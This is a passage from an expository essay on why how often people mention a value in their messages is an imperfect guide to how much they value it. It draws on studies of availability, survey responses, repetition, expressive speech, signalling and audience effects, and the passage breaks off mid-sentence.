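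P6 can want his country to be stable and seldom think about it, especially if he takes its stability for granted. The model's answer is the most extreme case of the frequency proxy, a count of zero, although no one had programmed the model to count.

Another participant, P3, had not discussed national security either, but the model gave him a 5, which matched his own answer. It based this on his interest in strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI, and his plans for law school. P3 was impressed that it had not rated him a 6, since he had also mentioned how horrific the subject matter of war games is. So a language model can sometimes estimate a value that a person has not voiced, if related subjects have come up. Newer models may do this more reliably.

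The model also gave too much weight to single remarks. P10 had written about living "as if I'm embarrassed to exist", and the model gave her a 6 for wanting never to be shamed. She gave herself a 3, explaining that she did not really care what others thought. P1 rated being wealthy a 5, but the model gave it a 2, partly because he had mentioned a cheap and tasty kebab, a remark that would have had almost no influence on a word count.

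The 15 participants (75%) who preferred the chart of their own answers in the blind comparison often said the bot had seen only a small part of their lives. P7, looking at a map of her topics, said that someone who keeps hearing about her job will form an impression based on it. But some of the five who preferred the model's chart had reasons to distrust the questionnaire. P2 had misread some of the questions, and P5 thought she had kept to the middle of the scale out of cultural habit.

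### The case for frequency

People probably talk more about what matters to them. Psychologists such as Jon Krosnick have studied what makes some attitudes more durable and influential than others. People who consider an issue personally important tend to report thinking and talking about it more, and their attitudes on it tend to change less and to predict their behaviour better. Someone who has argued about animal welfare for ten years probably cares about it more than about an issue she rarely mentions, such as parking.

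Talking also takes time that a person could spend on something else. Someone who argues about housing policy three evenings a week is making a small sacrifice for it, which is evidence that they give the issue weight. Reddit users join discussions by choice, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this is why people who value achievement and power write more about work there. Atari and colleagues similarly note that people talk more about food and relationships than about the price of shoelaces, which they call "surely not accidental".

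This argument works best for subjects that people are free to raise or ignore, and it supports an inference in only one direction. Years of voluntary argument about animal welfare suggest that the subject matters to P6, but never mentioning national stability in that time does not show that P6 considers it unimportant. The research on attitudes relies heavily on people's own reports of how often they discuss an issue, and the estimates that Atari and colleagues collected suggest that such reports can be far too high.

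Even so, the positive correlations in the early studies are real. A learner with no other information about a person would do slightly better with word counts than without them, at least for values such as tradition and universalism. The dictionary's counts don't help for security and power.

### Whether the questionnaire is the right standard

All the comparisons so far treat people's questionnaire answers as correct. Boyd and colleagues argue that questionnaires are a less accurate measure of values than text. A questionnaire gives everyone the same list of values, so a person whose guiding principle is to be a good mother has nowhere to say so. People also answer based on their theories about themselves, and P6 remarked that they may answer in ways that make them feel better. If the questionnaire is wrong, a system that learns from text could be right where the two disagree.

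Boyd and colleagues sorted what people wrote about their past week into 27 themes, such as chores, family care and gaming. Scores from a values survey were related to six of these themes, while themes from essays about people's values were related to 14. On Facebook, too, the value themes had many more links than the survey scores did with what people reported doing and thinking about.

But the measure of behaviour was also an essay by the same person. Someone who likes to write about family will do so in both essays, so the two will agree partly because of the author's habits. The Facebook comparison has the same problem, although Boyd and colleagues removed words that appeared in both sets of themes. They also reported that the behaviour essays matched people's answers to separate questions about recent activities, which suggests that the essays were accurate. But even an accurate account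 of a week mostly reflects circumstances. A parent of small children will write about family and spend the week on childcare, however much they value family relative to career.

A theme score can rest on very little text. Boyd and colleagues think such scores give a clearer picture than the survey did, and one of their examples is Participant Z, who wrote 84 words about values. Four of those words, or 4.76%, came from the work theme, compared with an average of 1.10%. Judging by the sample words listed for the theme, the four were "work", "hard" and two uses of "best". One "best" was about trying to stay positive and the other came from "hoping for the best", and neither has much to do with work.

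Other evidence supports the questionnaire. Ratings by people close to a person agreed with that person's self-ratings at 0.66, even after allowing for the average profile. If self-ratings were mostly self-flattery or noise, a friend or partner would have trouble reproducing them. This check is not fully independent, because the friend or partner answers the same kind of questionnaire and may have heard the person's theories about themselves. The questionnaire is also clearly limited as a guide to what people want, since it agreed at only 0.39 with the priorities people set for their own social media feeds.

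### Evidence that could decide

Low agreement between two measures cannot show which of them is wrong. Suppose text scores correlate with true weights at a, the questionnaire correlates with true weights at b, and their errors are unrelated. Then

r(text, questionnaire) = a × b.

An agreement of 0.3 between word counts and a questionnaire could mean that the questionnaire measures people's values very well (0.9) and word counts measure them poorly (0.33), or the reverse. Collecting more essays and questionnaires would give a more precise estimate of the 0.3 but wouldn't show how accurate each measure is.

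A third measure can separate them, if its errors are unrelated to those of the other two. The obvious candidate is what people choose when two values conflict. With choices as the third measure,

a² = r(text, questionnaire) × r(text, choices) / r(questionnaire, choices).

Suppose text and questionnaire correlate at 0.15, text and choices at 0.20, and questionnaire and choices at 0.45. If the three measures are related only through the value people hold, text correlates with that value at about 0.26 and the questionnaire at about 0.58, so the questionnaire is the better guide. If the two correlations with choices were swapped, text would be the better guide, even though text and questionnaire would still correlate at 0.15.

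The choices would have to involve giving something up. Boyd and colleagues mention records of what people buy or where they go as a possible measure of behaviour. Such records are more independent than an essay, but they can still reflect income or opportunity more than the weight people give their values. A stronger test would offer each person a series of real choices between pairs of values and vary how much one option offers, as with the nurse who turned down £8,000 for her Saturdays and accepted £12,000. Researchers could then see whether each person's messages or questionnaire answers better predicted where they would switch. Atari and colleagues likewise call for experiments on how much weight people give moral considerations when making decisions.

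None of the studies described here included such choices, so they don't show how well either text or questionnaires measure weight. For P6, it would be more useful to find out how much extra tax he would pay to keep his country stable. Asking him to rate national stability again would not help much, because he has now read the model's explanation.

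## How memory and circumstances decide which values get voiced

P6, the doctoral student who wanted his country to be stable but never mentioned it, explained that he just didn't think about it. People can only voice what comes to mind, and psychologists call the ease with which a thought comes to mind its accessibility. In the formula for expected words, the chance p(k) that a person takes an opportunity to voice a value therefore has two parts:

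p(k) = a(k) × v(k),

where a(k) is the chance that the value comes to mind on that occasion, and v(k) is the chance that the person, having thought of it, goes on to say it. The second part depends largely on the audience. The first depends on memory and on what is happening around the person.

Suppose a friend messages the sales manager to ask whether she would like to fly to Lisbon in May. The message brings to mind two or three of the dozens of thoughts she could come up with in an hour, and she bases her reply on those. If her credit card bill arrived that morning, she will probably mention the cost. If she watched floods on the news the previous evening, she may mention emissions instead. She cares about both in either case, and what she would give up for each doesn't change. A learner that saw only one reply would be judging her priorities partly by what she had happened to see recently.

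### What comes to mind most easily

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) reported ten studies of how people judge frequency. They proposed that people often rely on how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. In one study, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, such as K and R, appears more often as the first or third letter of a word. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people chose the first for most of them. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words like "ask", where K comes third. People did no better in a version of the task that paid them for accuracy.

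In another study, people heard a list of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people who then judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Another 86 people wrote down all the names they could remember, on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others.

The second group's task is closer to a learner's problem, because the group produced a text. Famous names made up 49% of the names people heard and 59% of the names they wrote down. Anyone who had only the written lists would overestimate the share of famous names, even though the writers were trying to be complete. Someone replying to a friend about Lisbon isn't trying to be complete, so the distortion could well be greater. But the experiment tested names rather than values, and it doesn't show how much greater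 the distortion might be.

Tversky and Kahneman stress that ease of recall is usually informative, because common things are easier to remember than rare ones. The same should hold for values. A value that has guided many of a person's decisions will have left many memories, some of which will come to mind when a friend asks a question. But a single humiliating argument about money can come to mind just as easily. People overestimate how often they discuss morality, perhaps for a similar reason.

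### Opinions as samples

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, used accessibility to explain why people's political opinions seem so unstable. When interviewers asked the same Americans the same questions twice in 1980, six months apart, only about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Zaller and Feldman's explanation rests on three assumptions:

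- Most people hold reasons on both sides of most issues. Zaller and Feldman call these reasons "considerations".
- People answer a question by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment.
- Which considerations come to mind is partly a matter of chance, but recent thoughts have an advantage.

A 1987 survey used to test the theory interviewed 457 people in May and 360 of them again in June. One respondent, a teacher, strongly favoured more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher could have given both answers without changing any belief between the interviews or feeling any conflict during either one. A learner with only the May interview would have a confident, well-argued statement of half the teacher's views.

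The survey suggests that this is common. Among respondents who answered a question and then said what had gone through their minds, between 36% and 48% showed some sign of conflict, depending on the issue. When other respondents had to discuss the main ideas in the question before answering, about 75% showed some sign of conflict. Part of the increase must come from the second method, which asked about both sides of the issue. Still, the discussion brought up considerations that people already held, and a quick answer had left many of them out.

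Conflict across the two interviews predicted whether a person would change their answer, but conflict within a single interview hardly did. Among people who discussed the question before answering, those whose remarks all pointed the same way in both months gave the same answer 73% to 88% of the time, compared with 54% to 63% for those whose remarks were evenly split. A system that learns from text can therefore find a conflict in messages from two different months that it would miss in one long message.

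One question can cue the value a person voices in answering the next. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% among people who had first said whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. The first question presumably brought fairness to mind. Later research found these effects mainly among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and said it was very important to them. Earlier questions moved their answers by an average of 19 percentage points. So the previous question can determine which of their reasons people voice, even on issues that matter a great deal to them.

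### What many samples can reveal

If each answer is a sample, then many answers should be more informative than one. Zaller and Feldman give the example of a person for whom 80% of the considerations on an issue favour the liberal side. If only one consideration comes to mind each time, the chance of the same answer on two occasions is

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

Over a hundred occasions, the person will give the liberal answer about 80 times, even though their individual answers look unstable. Counting works well here because it averages out chance influences on each answer and reveals a stable tendency, provided the occasions are varied enough.

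A learner that counts a person's remarks recovers the mix of considerations in the person's head. Suppose a nurse turned down a better-paid job to keep her Saturdays with her daughter, and that she has five reasons that bear on the decision. Four concern money (the rent, the car, her pension and a holiday), and one concerns her daughter. If one reason comes to mind at a time, and all are equally likely, four-fifths of her remarks about the job will be about money. A learner that read a hundred of them would estimate this share quite accurately but wrongly predict that she would take the job.

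In Zaller and Feldman's theory, each consideration that comes to mind counts equally, so the mix of considerations determines a survey answer. If people decided whether to make real sacrifices in the same way, how often they voice a value would be a much better guide to its weight than it has seemed so far. But a survey answer takes seconds and has no consequences for the respondent, while the nurse has weeks to decide and will live with the result. She has time for the fifth reason to come to mind and outweigh the other four.

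The theory also fits some opinions better than others. Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, found that reframing a question changed the pattern of support in only two of the four issue areas he tested. He later acknowledged that his 1992 book's version of the theory overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape. Other psychologists argue that people often recall an earlier judgement without revisiting the reasons for it. The manager probably doesn't decide afresh each time whether to lie to a customer. Her answer would be stable, but it would appear in her messages only when a situation prompted it.

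### How voicing a view affects the speaker

Voicing a view makes it easier to recall. Powell and Fazio (1984), in *Attitude Accessibility as a Function of Repeated Attitudinal Expression*, had people state their attitude to an issue zero, one, three or six times, then timed their response to another question about it. The more often people had stated an attitude, the faster they responded, and the first few statements made the most difference.

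Voicing a value makes it come to mind more easily, so the person is more likely to voice it again. Two values with the same weight could therefore take up very different shares of a person's text just because a new job happened to bring up one of them first.

Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, investigated whether repetition also makes views more extreme. In their second experiment, 61 students saw issues such as gun control and nuclear power on a screen for nine seconds at a time and said aloud how they felt about each. The researchers told them that having no strong feeling was fine. Each issue appeared one, three or five times. The students then rated their support for these issues, and for some they had not discussed, on a 29-point scale. The researchers measured how far each rating was from the midpoint, up to a maximum of 14.

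| Times the student had spoken about the issue | Average distance from the midpoint |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.98 |
| 1 | 7.78 |
| 3 | 8.20 |
| 5 | 9.08 |

Students rated issues they had spoken about five times 1.1 points further from the midpoint than issues they had not spoken about, about 8% of the possible distance. Speaking once made no visible difference. The spoken statements also tended to become more extreme and less detailed with repetition, although both trends fell just short of statistical significance.

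The effect depends on how people express themselves. In the first experiment, 150 students gave written answers. Those who chose between two words, such as "good" and "bad", became more extreme with repetition, but those who marked a 9-point scale did not. Downing and colleagues suspect that the second group remembered roughly which number they had marked and stuck to it. Everyday messages are more like the two-word choice, since people write that they "hate Mondays" and rarely rate them on a scale.

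A third experiment suggests the process may have little to do with values. Fifty-five students saw Chinese characters in shades from red through purple to blue and named the colour each time. Later, they remembered the characters they had seen most often as closer to pure red or pure blue. The students had no stake in the colours, so repetition can make a judgement more extreme without making its object matter more. Downing and colleagues do not insist that the same process was at work in all three experiments.

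Brauer and colleagues (1995) write that repeated exposure to something and long thought about it can also make attitudes more extreme, so speech may not be necessary. A person who silently broods about money might therefore change as much as one who complains about it, but only the complaints would appear in the text a system learns from.

### When repetition would make frequency a better guide

So a person who keeps repeating a value may be changing it as well as giving a distorted report of it. If the change is large enough, the report becomes more accurate over time. The sales manager mentioned achievement 200 times in a year and honesty 5 times, although she gave honesty a weight of 0.5 and achievement only 0.2. Suppose each mention added a fixed amount g to a value's weight. Achievement would catch up with honesty by the end of the year if

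g × (200 − 5) = 0.5 − 0.2,

which makes g about 0.0015. After that, a learner that ranked the two values by frequency would have them in the right order, because a year of talking about targets had made her care about them more.

There is no evidence yet that mentioning a value increases its weight. Downing and colleagues measured how far students leaned for or against something, not what they would give up for it. Someone can be completely opposed to offshore drilling and still not give up an evening to stop it. The researchers also suspect that the change fades. If weight behaves like speed of recall, most of the increase comes from the first few mentions. The manager's two-hundredth remark about targets would then add almost nothing, but a learner that counted mentions would treat it the same as the first.

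How often someone voices a value could also help a learner predict their behaviour, even if the value's weight hasn't changed. Research by Fazio, which Downing and colleagues build on, found that people act more consistently on attitudes that come to mind easily. In a hurry, the manager may think only of her target and promise a customer a delivery date she can't meet. Given a minute to think, she would have remembered that she hates misleading people. Her word counts are therefore a better guide to what she will do when rushed than to what she would give up.

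Even if a year of talking about targets did make her care more about them, she might later wish it hadn't. An assistant that greeted her every morning with her sales figures would both remind her of her targets and keep her talking about them. The repetition would also affect the model that reads it.

### News and topics

Many cues come from the news. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what they were most concerned about, regardless of what politicians were saying. The voters' concerns closely matched the issues the news media were emphasising. McCombs and Shaw published the result in 1972 and called the effect agenda-setting. News coverage does a lot to determine which issues people have in mind, even if it might not do much to change their opinions on those issues.

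A match between voters and media in one campaign can't show which influenced the other, since editors also try to cover what worries their readers. The survey question also asked voters what concerned them "these days", which is closer to salience than to weight. Later work on television news, which Zaller and Feldman discuss, supports the idea that coverage brings some ideas to mind more easily when people judge a president, and suggests that this can happen without any lasting change in their underlying attitudes.

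Between their first and second experiments on repetition, Downing and colleagues replaced the topic of aid to the Contras, a Nicaraguan rebel force, with that of US forces in Saudi Arabia, because the issues in the news had changed. Someone who cared about peace throughout would have had to express that concern through different topics in each period. A learner that organised its profile of that person by topic might record one passing interest in Nicaragua and another in the Gulf.

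*Similar moral values, different agendas* (2026) analyzed 1,578,057 social media posts by members of the US Congress between 2019 and 2023. Democrats and Republicans hardly differed in the kinds of moral language they used, such as the language of harm and care, but they used it about different issues. A profile based on topics could therefore make two politicians look further apart in their values than one based on their moral language. The analysis did not test whether news coverage had led the two parties to different issues.

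The same value can also lead people to talk about different topics in ordinary life. In *ValuesML*, Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026) cite research finding that people in different countries associate environmental protection, a widely held value, with different actions. Brazilians tend to think of saving water, and people in the UK of recycling. A learner that judged concern for the environment by talk of recycling would underestimate how much Brazilians care about it.

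### What a genre brings up

Some values are more prominent in certain kinds of writing, whoever the author is. Lake, Sneddon and Karl report the largest study so far in which people, not software, identified the values in political texts. Sixty-six experts on values coded 2,678 texts in nine languages. Security and power were the most prominent values, and tradition and hedonism the least. The ranking was much the same in every language.

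Lake and colleagues then compared how prominent each value is in political texts with how important people consider it, using nationally representative samples totaling 156,623 people. The two did not match, and the prominent values also differed from those associated with being politically engaged. Power is an especially clear example, because it is the most prominent value in political texts although most people rate it low.

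The subject matter probably explains much of this. Scharfbillig and colleagues describe a closely related collection of 2,648 news articles and party manifestos, also in nine languages and coded by 66 experts. Its topics include national security, crime, immigration, energy and international relations. People writing about these topics have many reasons to mention safety and control, and very few to mention pleasure. Researchers choose the topics for such a collection, so the prominence of security partly reflects their choices.

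The mismatch shows that a society's political texts are a misleading guide to its priorities. It doesn't show that any one author's writing misrepresents that author, because journalists and parties wrote the texts while members of the public rated the values. Still, a system that learns from someone who posts mostly about politics could be misled in a similar way, because political writing brings up security and power whether or not the person gives them much weight.

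Scharfbillig and colleagues had their coders record whether each text presented a value as attained or as constrained. "Crime has fallen again" and "nobody is safe on this estate" both express security, but the second describes a threat to it. If a person mentions security only when it is under threat, how often they mention it may depend more on how safe the estate is than on how much they value security.

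### Passing cues and lasting circumstances

News stories and survey questions pass, so a learner can reduce their influence by reading more. Circumstances that last for years are harder to deal with. Suppose a woman mentions illness in 90% of her messages when someone at home is ill and in 5% when everyone is well. If illness is present for a fraction q of her messages, the share that mention it is

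0.9 × q + 0.05 × (1 − q).

If her husband breaks his hip and is ill for two weeks of the year, the share for that year is about 8%. After ten years with no other illness, it is back to about 5%. If he instead develops Parkinson's disease and she looks after him at home, so that illness is present for 80% of her messages, the share rises to 73% and stays there however many years the learner reads.

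By then she has written thousands of messages about tablets, falls, appointments and benefit forms. She may give great weight to health, or to looking after her husband, or the messages may only reflect that he is ill. She could have written the same messages in every case. Even a learner that correctly detected that a value was involved might pick the wrong one. It could take her messages about falls as evidence that she values personal security, when her motive is loyalty.

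Zaller and Feldman expected people with more interest in an issue to have more to say about it, but the survey had not asked about interest, so they used people's circumstances as a substitute. Black respondents raised more considerations than white respondents about government aid to minorities, and government employees had slightly more to say than others about government services. These differences could reflect people's values, their experiences, or both. Unemployed people had no more to say than others about guaranteed jobs, so a system that learns from text can't assume that a pressing circumstance will always lead people to say more about a related issue.

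### When people choose their circumstances

However, people partly choose their circumstances. A man who becomes a hospice nurse will write about dying because of his job, but he chose that job, presumably in part because of his values. The formula for expected words leaves out this evidence because it treats opportunities as fixed. A learner that discounted everything the nurse wrote at work would miss one of the clearest signs of what he cares about.

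The strength of this evidence depends on what else the person could have done. Suppose that, before learning anything about the woman's situation, a learner thinks she is equally likely to give caring a high weight or a low one. Let h be the chance that someone in her position who gives caring a high weight would become a carer, and let l be the chance for someone who gives it a low weight. Once the learner knows she is a carer, the probability that she gives caring a high weight is h / (h + l).

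| Alternatives to caring at home | h | l | Probability of a high weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| Some, but expensive | 0.80 | 0.50 | 62% |
| Good and affordable | 0.60 | 0.10 | 86% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why six years of caring can be strong evidence of what the carer values in one family and almost no evidence in another. To tell the difference, the learner needs to know about money, relatives and the local care home, which the carer may have mentioned only once or twice.

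The evidence also comes from her being a carer, which the learner could have discovered from a single message. If carers of both kinds write about illness equally often, a thousand more messages about tablets add nothing. A message in which she turns down a funded place in a good care home would add a lot, because she had a real alternative. Years of staying can also count as evidence, but only to the extent that she could have left.

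Her values may also have changed. She might have become a carer because there was nobody else and, after years of doing it and talking about it, come to care about it deeply. The experiments on repetition make this conceivable, but they involved only a few minutes of talking about gun control, which is very different from looking after someone for six years.

If her husband dies, the cue disappears, and her messages about illness may drop back to 5%. She may care as much as ever about looking after people and have fewer occasions to say so, but a learner that relied on frequency would conclude that her values had changed. If she starts giving up her Tuesdays to drive a neighbour to dialysis, the learner's only evidence may be a text that says "back by four".

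## How speaking to an audience changes which values are voiced

The woman who sends the message "Back by four" wants her daughter to know when to expect her, so she leaves out the neighbour, the dialysis and her reasons for driving. Almost everything a text-based preference learner reads was likewise written for somebody. Once a value has come to mind, the chance v(k) that a person voices it depends on who will read the message and what the writer wants from them.

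### Reports and instruments

Researchers in content analysis, a field that classifies and usually counts what texts contain, were arguing about this problem in the 1950s. According to Franzosi, in *Content Analysis*, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool wrote in 1959 that the field had mainly counted frequencies in the 1930s and 1940s. In the same conference volume, the psychologist George Mahl questioned whether what people say can be read so directly.

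Gilbert Shapiro, in a chapter of *Text Analysis for the Social Sciences* (Roberts, 1997), explains that Mahl was dealing with the problem of deception. If words are "representational", they express what the speaker thinks or feels, so a more anxious person will use anxious words more often. If they are "instrumental", the speaker uses them to get something from the listener. A child who says "my tummy hurts" on a school morning may have a stomach ache or may want to avoid a spelling test. The child who wants to avoid the test has just as much reason to repeat the complaint, and will probably repeat it more often if the parent looks doubtful.

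Propaganda is an extreme case of instrumental speech. *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (George, 1956) examines how analysts at the US Federal Communications Commission tried to work out an enemy's plans from its propaganda during the Second World War. If a radio station starts telling listeners every evening that there is plenty of bread, the government may be proud of the harvest, running out of bread, or trying to stop a rumour. An analyst can't choose between these explanations by counting mentions of bread and has to ask what the broadcaster wanted that audience to believe.

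George argued in 1949 that ignoring frequencies can sometimes give a more accurate picture. Franzosi gives the example of a police interrogator, who may listen for hours and care about a single "I did it". *Models of Messages* (1967), a paper on how analysts draw conclusions from texts, points out that methods based on statistical association assume the text is "not purposively intended". Using frequency as a proxy for a value's weight requires a similar assumption, but most messages have a purpose.

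Counts can also fail to distinguish a state of mind from an imitation of it. An encyclopedia article also called *Content Analysis* describes a 1959 study in which Osgood and Walker measured features such as repetition and signs of inner conflict in suicide letters, ordinary letters and imitation suicide letters. Most of their predictions held when they compared the genuine suicide letters with the ordinary letters, but the results were less clear for the imitations.

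To see why instrumental speech breaks the link between count and weight, suppose that a person voices a value whenever they gain something by it, and that

gain = E + R + q × S,

where E is the satisfaction of saying it, R is the effect on what the audience thinks of the speaker, q is the chance that the remark changes what happens, and S is how much the speaker has at stake. A value's weight affects S. It may also affect E, because people often enjoy standing up for what they care about, but they can enjoy saying things they care about very little.

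When a couple are deciding whether to move to Leeds, what each of them says has a large chance of changing the decision, so what they say will depend a good deal on what they stand to lose. When one of them posts about national housing policy, the post has practically no chance of changing that policy. They may have a great deal at stake, but what they gain from posting depends almost entirely on how good it feels and who is reading.

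### Speech as cheering

Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky applied similar reasoning to elections in their 1993 book *Democracy and Decision*. Suppose a new tax would cost a voter £1,000, and the chance that one vote decides the result is 1 in 10 million. The expected cost of voting for the tax is

£1,000 / 10,000,000 = £0.0001,

or a hundredth of a penny. A voter who gets even a penny's worth of pleasure from feeling generous will vote for it, although the same person might refuse to pay if the choice were theirs alone. Brennan and Lomasky compare voting to cheering at a match, which fans do without expecting to change the score.

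Speech of this kind is expressive: people use it to vent, cheer or show allegiance rather than to report a considered priority. The voter isn't necessarily a hypocrite, since some people would happily pay the £1,000. But the generous voter and the one who only likes feeling generous vote the same way, so their votes don't distinguish them. Posts distinguish them even less well, because a person can post forty times a day. Expressive speech therefore tends to inflate mentions of values, especially those that are fun to cheer for, more than mundane ones such as keeping receipts.

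Researchers have tried to measure expressive speech in surveys by paying people for accurate answers. Democrats and Republicans often disagree about facts, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. In 2015, John Bullock and colleagues reported that small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties by more than half. When they also paid a smaller amount for "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%. Many people who had given their party's answer apparently weren't sure it was true.

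Just after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at his inauguration and at Barack Obama's in 2009, and asked which photograph had more people. About 15% of Trump voters chose the visibly emptier one, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton voters. It seems very unlikely that so many Trump voters had misjudged the crowds.

Later studies found smaller effects. In 2018, Adam Berinsky used several methods to discourage cheering in surveys about political rumours and found little sign of it. Most people who said they believed a rumour seemed to mean it. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar found in 2021 that much of the gap between the parties remained when they paid people for correct answers. Payment can also distort answers, because someone who wants the money may give whatever answer they expect the researchers to mark as correct.

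Some partisan talk expresses support for a party rather than sincere belief, but probably less of it than the first experiments suggested. These experiments also concern facts, so researchers can pay people for correct answers. That method doesn't work for values, because researchers have no correct answer for how much a person values loyalty.

### Speech as a signal

The term R in the formula represents signalling, which is speech chosen for what it leads an audience to believe about the speaker. Jillian Jordan and David Rand have studied moral outrage as a signal. Condemning a selfish person can make the speaker look trustworthy, but so can being generous. If people express outrage partly to improve their reputation, they should express less of it when they have another way to look good.

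In anonymous online experiments with 8,440 participants, published in 2020, Jordan and Rand found that people reported more outrage at someone else's selfishness when they had no chance to share money themselves. This is surprising because neither outrage nor sharing could improve an anonymous participant's reputation. Jordan and Rand suggest that people are so used to protecting their reputations that they react as if those were at stake even when nobody is watching.

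Even private writing may be shaped by an audience. The encyclopedia article *Content Analysis* warns that what goes into a diary may depend on whether the author wrote it for others to read. Someone telling an AI assistant about a quarrel may also describe it in a way that makes them look good, although the only reader is a program.

In their 2016 article "Moral Grandstanding", the philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke describe a kind of signalling in which people use moral talk to get others to think of them as morally respectable. One habit they describe is piling on, where a person joins in after everyone else has already condemned something. This adds mentions but little information, so it would mislead a learner that counts how often a value is mentioned. Another is ramping up, where each speaker tries to outdo the last. If one person says a minister should apologise, the next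 calls for a resignation and the one after that for a prison sentence. This would mislead a learner that rates how strongly people express a value, even if each person spoke only once.

People who are signalling to an audience mention the values it admires more often and the values it dislikes less often. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suspected this effect when their dictionary failed to detect who valued power. The effect varies because audiences admire different things. A trader might emphasize ambition at work and hide it from the in-laws, so a learner with access only to the work account would reach the opposite conclusion from one with access only to the family chat.

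People also choose words for their effect on software. In 2023, Cheng Li and colleagues found that adding sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to a prompt could improve the answers of the language models of the time. Someone who picked up this habit might mention their career in hundreds of prompts. An assistant that built a profile from those prompts could conclude that the user was very ambitious, even if they had added the sentence only to get better answers.

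### How likes and shares teach people what to say

Speakers learn from how their audiences respond. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, studied 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million of their tweets. About half the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's US Supreme Court confirmation hearings. The others, who were generally less political, had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane. A program trained on 26,000 labelled tweets classified whether each tweet expressed moral outrage, with 75% accuracy.

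The researchers then compared how much outrage each user expressed on a given day with the likes and shares their outraged tweets had received the day before. They adjusted for each user's number of tweets, number of followers, outrage over the past week, and feedback on other tweets. When likes and shares for outraged tweets doubled, users expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day they tweeted.

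That effect is small, and one day of popularity would barely change a learner's estimate of anyone's values, but Brady and colleagues argue that it could add up over time and across a network. They also found that recent feedback had less effect on people who had been tweeting for longer. These people may have already learned what their followers liked. If so, the daily figure understates how much years of likes had shaped the text a learner would read.

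People also expressed more outrage when the accounts they followed and were followed by were more politically extreme. This held after the researchers adjusted for the person's own politics, so two people with the same views could leave different records depending on who was in their network. Tweet histories alone can't rule out that angry people seek out extreme networks.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers ran two experiments with 120 people each on a simulated version of Twitter. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets presented as coming from a new network. They then chose 30 times which of two political tweets to post, and could earn a bonus for collecting likes. When three-quarters of the tweets they had scrolled through were outraged, the odds were about 5 to 1 that they would choose an outraged tweet first. When none were, most people started with a neutral tweet. But in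 the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes whatever mix of tweets participants had seen, and even people who had seen only neutral tweets gradually switched to outrage.

The experiments asked people to pursue likes, so they show that people can learn what an audience rewards, but not how often people let those rewards guide them in ordinary life. Still, participants posted more and more outrage about subjects such as immigration and health care within a single session, though nothing had happened to make them care more about these subjects.

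William Brady and colleagues stress that they measured the expression of outrage, not the feeling. In a study published in 2023, Brady and other researchers asked Twitter users, soon after they had posted, how outraged they had felt. People who read the tweets thought the users had been more outraged than the users reported. A language model that judged tone the way those readers did would also overestimate how outraged the users felt.

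### What people keep to themselves

In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the economist Timur Kuran distinguishes a person's private preference from the one they express publicly. He calls it "preference falsification" when people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. An employee whose boss admires long hours may care more about having weekends off than about anything else in the job. Saying so would be risky, so the employee doesn't mention weekends and tells the team chat how exciting the project is.

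People who conceal a value mention it less, but they often also mention another value more, because staying silent can look suspicious. In the formula, R is large and negative for weekends and positive for enthusiasm. A learner would be wrong about both values, and reading more of the team chat would make it more confident in those errors.

Sometimes the more people care about something, the more reason they have to keep quiet about it. A member of a banned church who cares little about it might let something slip, since they could leave. A member who has built their life around the church could lose what they value most through a careless message. Their messages might never mention religion, even if they often mention things that matter less to them, such as football.

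When people conceal their values, whether one person voices a value also depends on whether others do. Kuran explains sudden revolutions, such as those in Eastern Europe in 1989, by supposing that people differ in how many others must speak out before they will. Suppose all ten people in an office want to stop working weekends. One will complain whatever the others do, one will complain after one other person has, one after two others have, and so on up to nine. The first complaint prompts the second, which prompts the third, until all ten have complained.

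Now suppose the second person is slightly more cautious and waits for two others to complain instead of one. The first person complains and nobody follows. All ten want their weekends as much as before, but a learner that read the office chat would find one unhappy employee instead of ten. If a newcomer with nothing to lose joined and complained, the other nine would follow. The learner might then report that the staff's values had changed that week.

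### One person with several audiences

Koo and colleagues built Value Faces to study how people present themselves to different audiences. The system creates a separate value profile for each of a person's relationships. The 18 participants each uploaded three to seven chat logs, 79 in total, from services such as WhatsApp, Discord and Slack.

To test whether the profiles really differed, the researchers held back some conversations from each log and built a profile of the relationship from the rest. Using only the value ratings, without names or topics, a program then assigned each held-out conversation to whichever of the person's relationships had the most similar profile. It was right 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% for guessing, and beat guessing for 16 of the 18 people.

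So the same person voices noticeably different values to different people, although the program matched almost two-thirds of the conversations to the wrong relationship. Participants were partly aware of these differences, and their judgements were more likely to agree with the program's when it inferred a larger difference.

The topic can change from one chat to another along with the audience. One man scored high on achievement in a group devoted to speedrunning (finishing video games as fast as possible) because that was what the group talked about. Another participant's chats allow a fairer comparison, since he uploaded two from group projects with similar classmates. His messages showed more power and less benevolence in the project he led than in the one where he was an ordinary member. A learner that had only one of these chats could have mistaken his role in that project for his general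 character.

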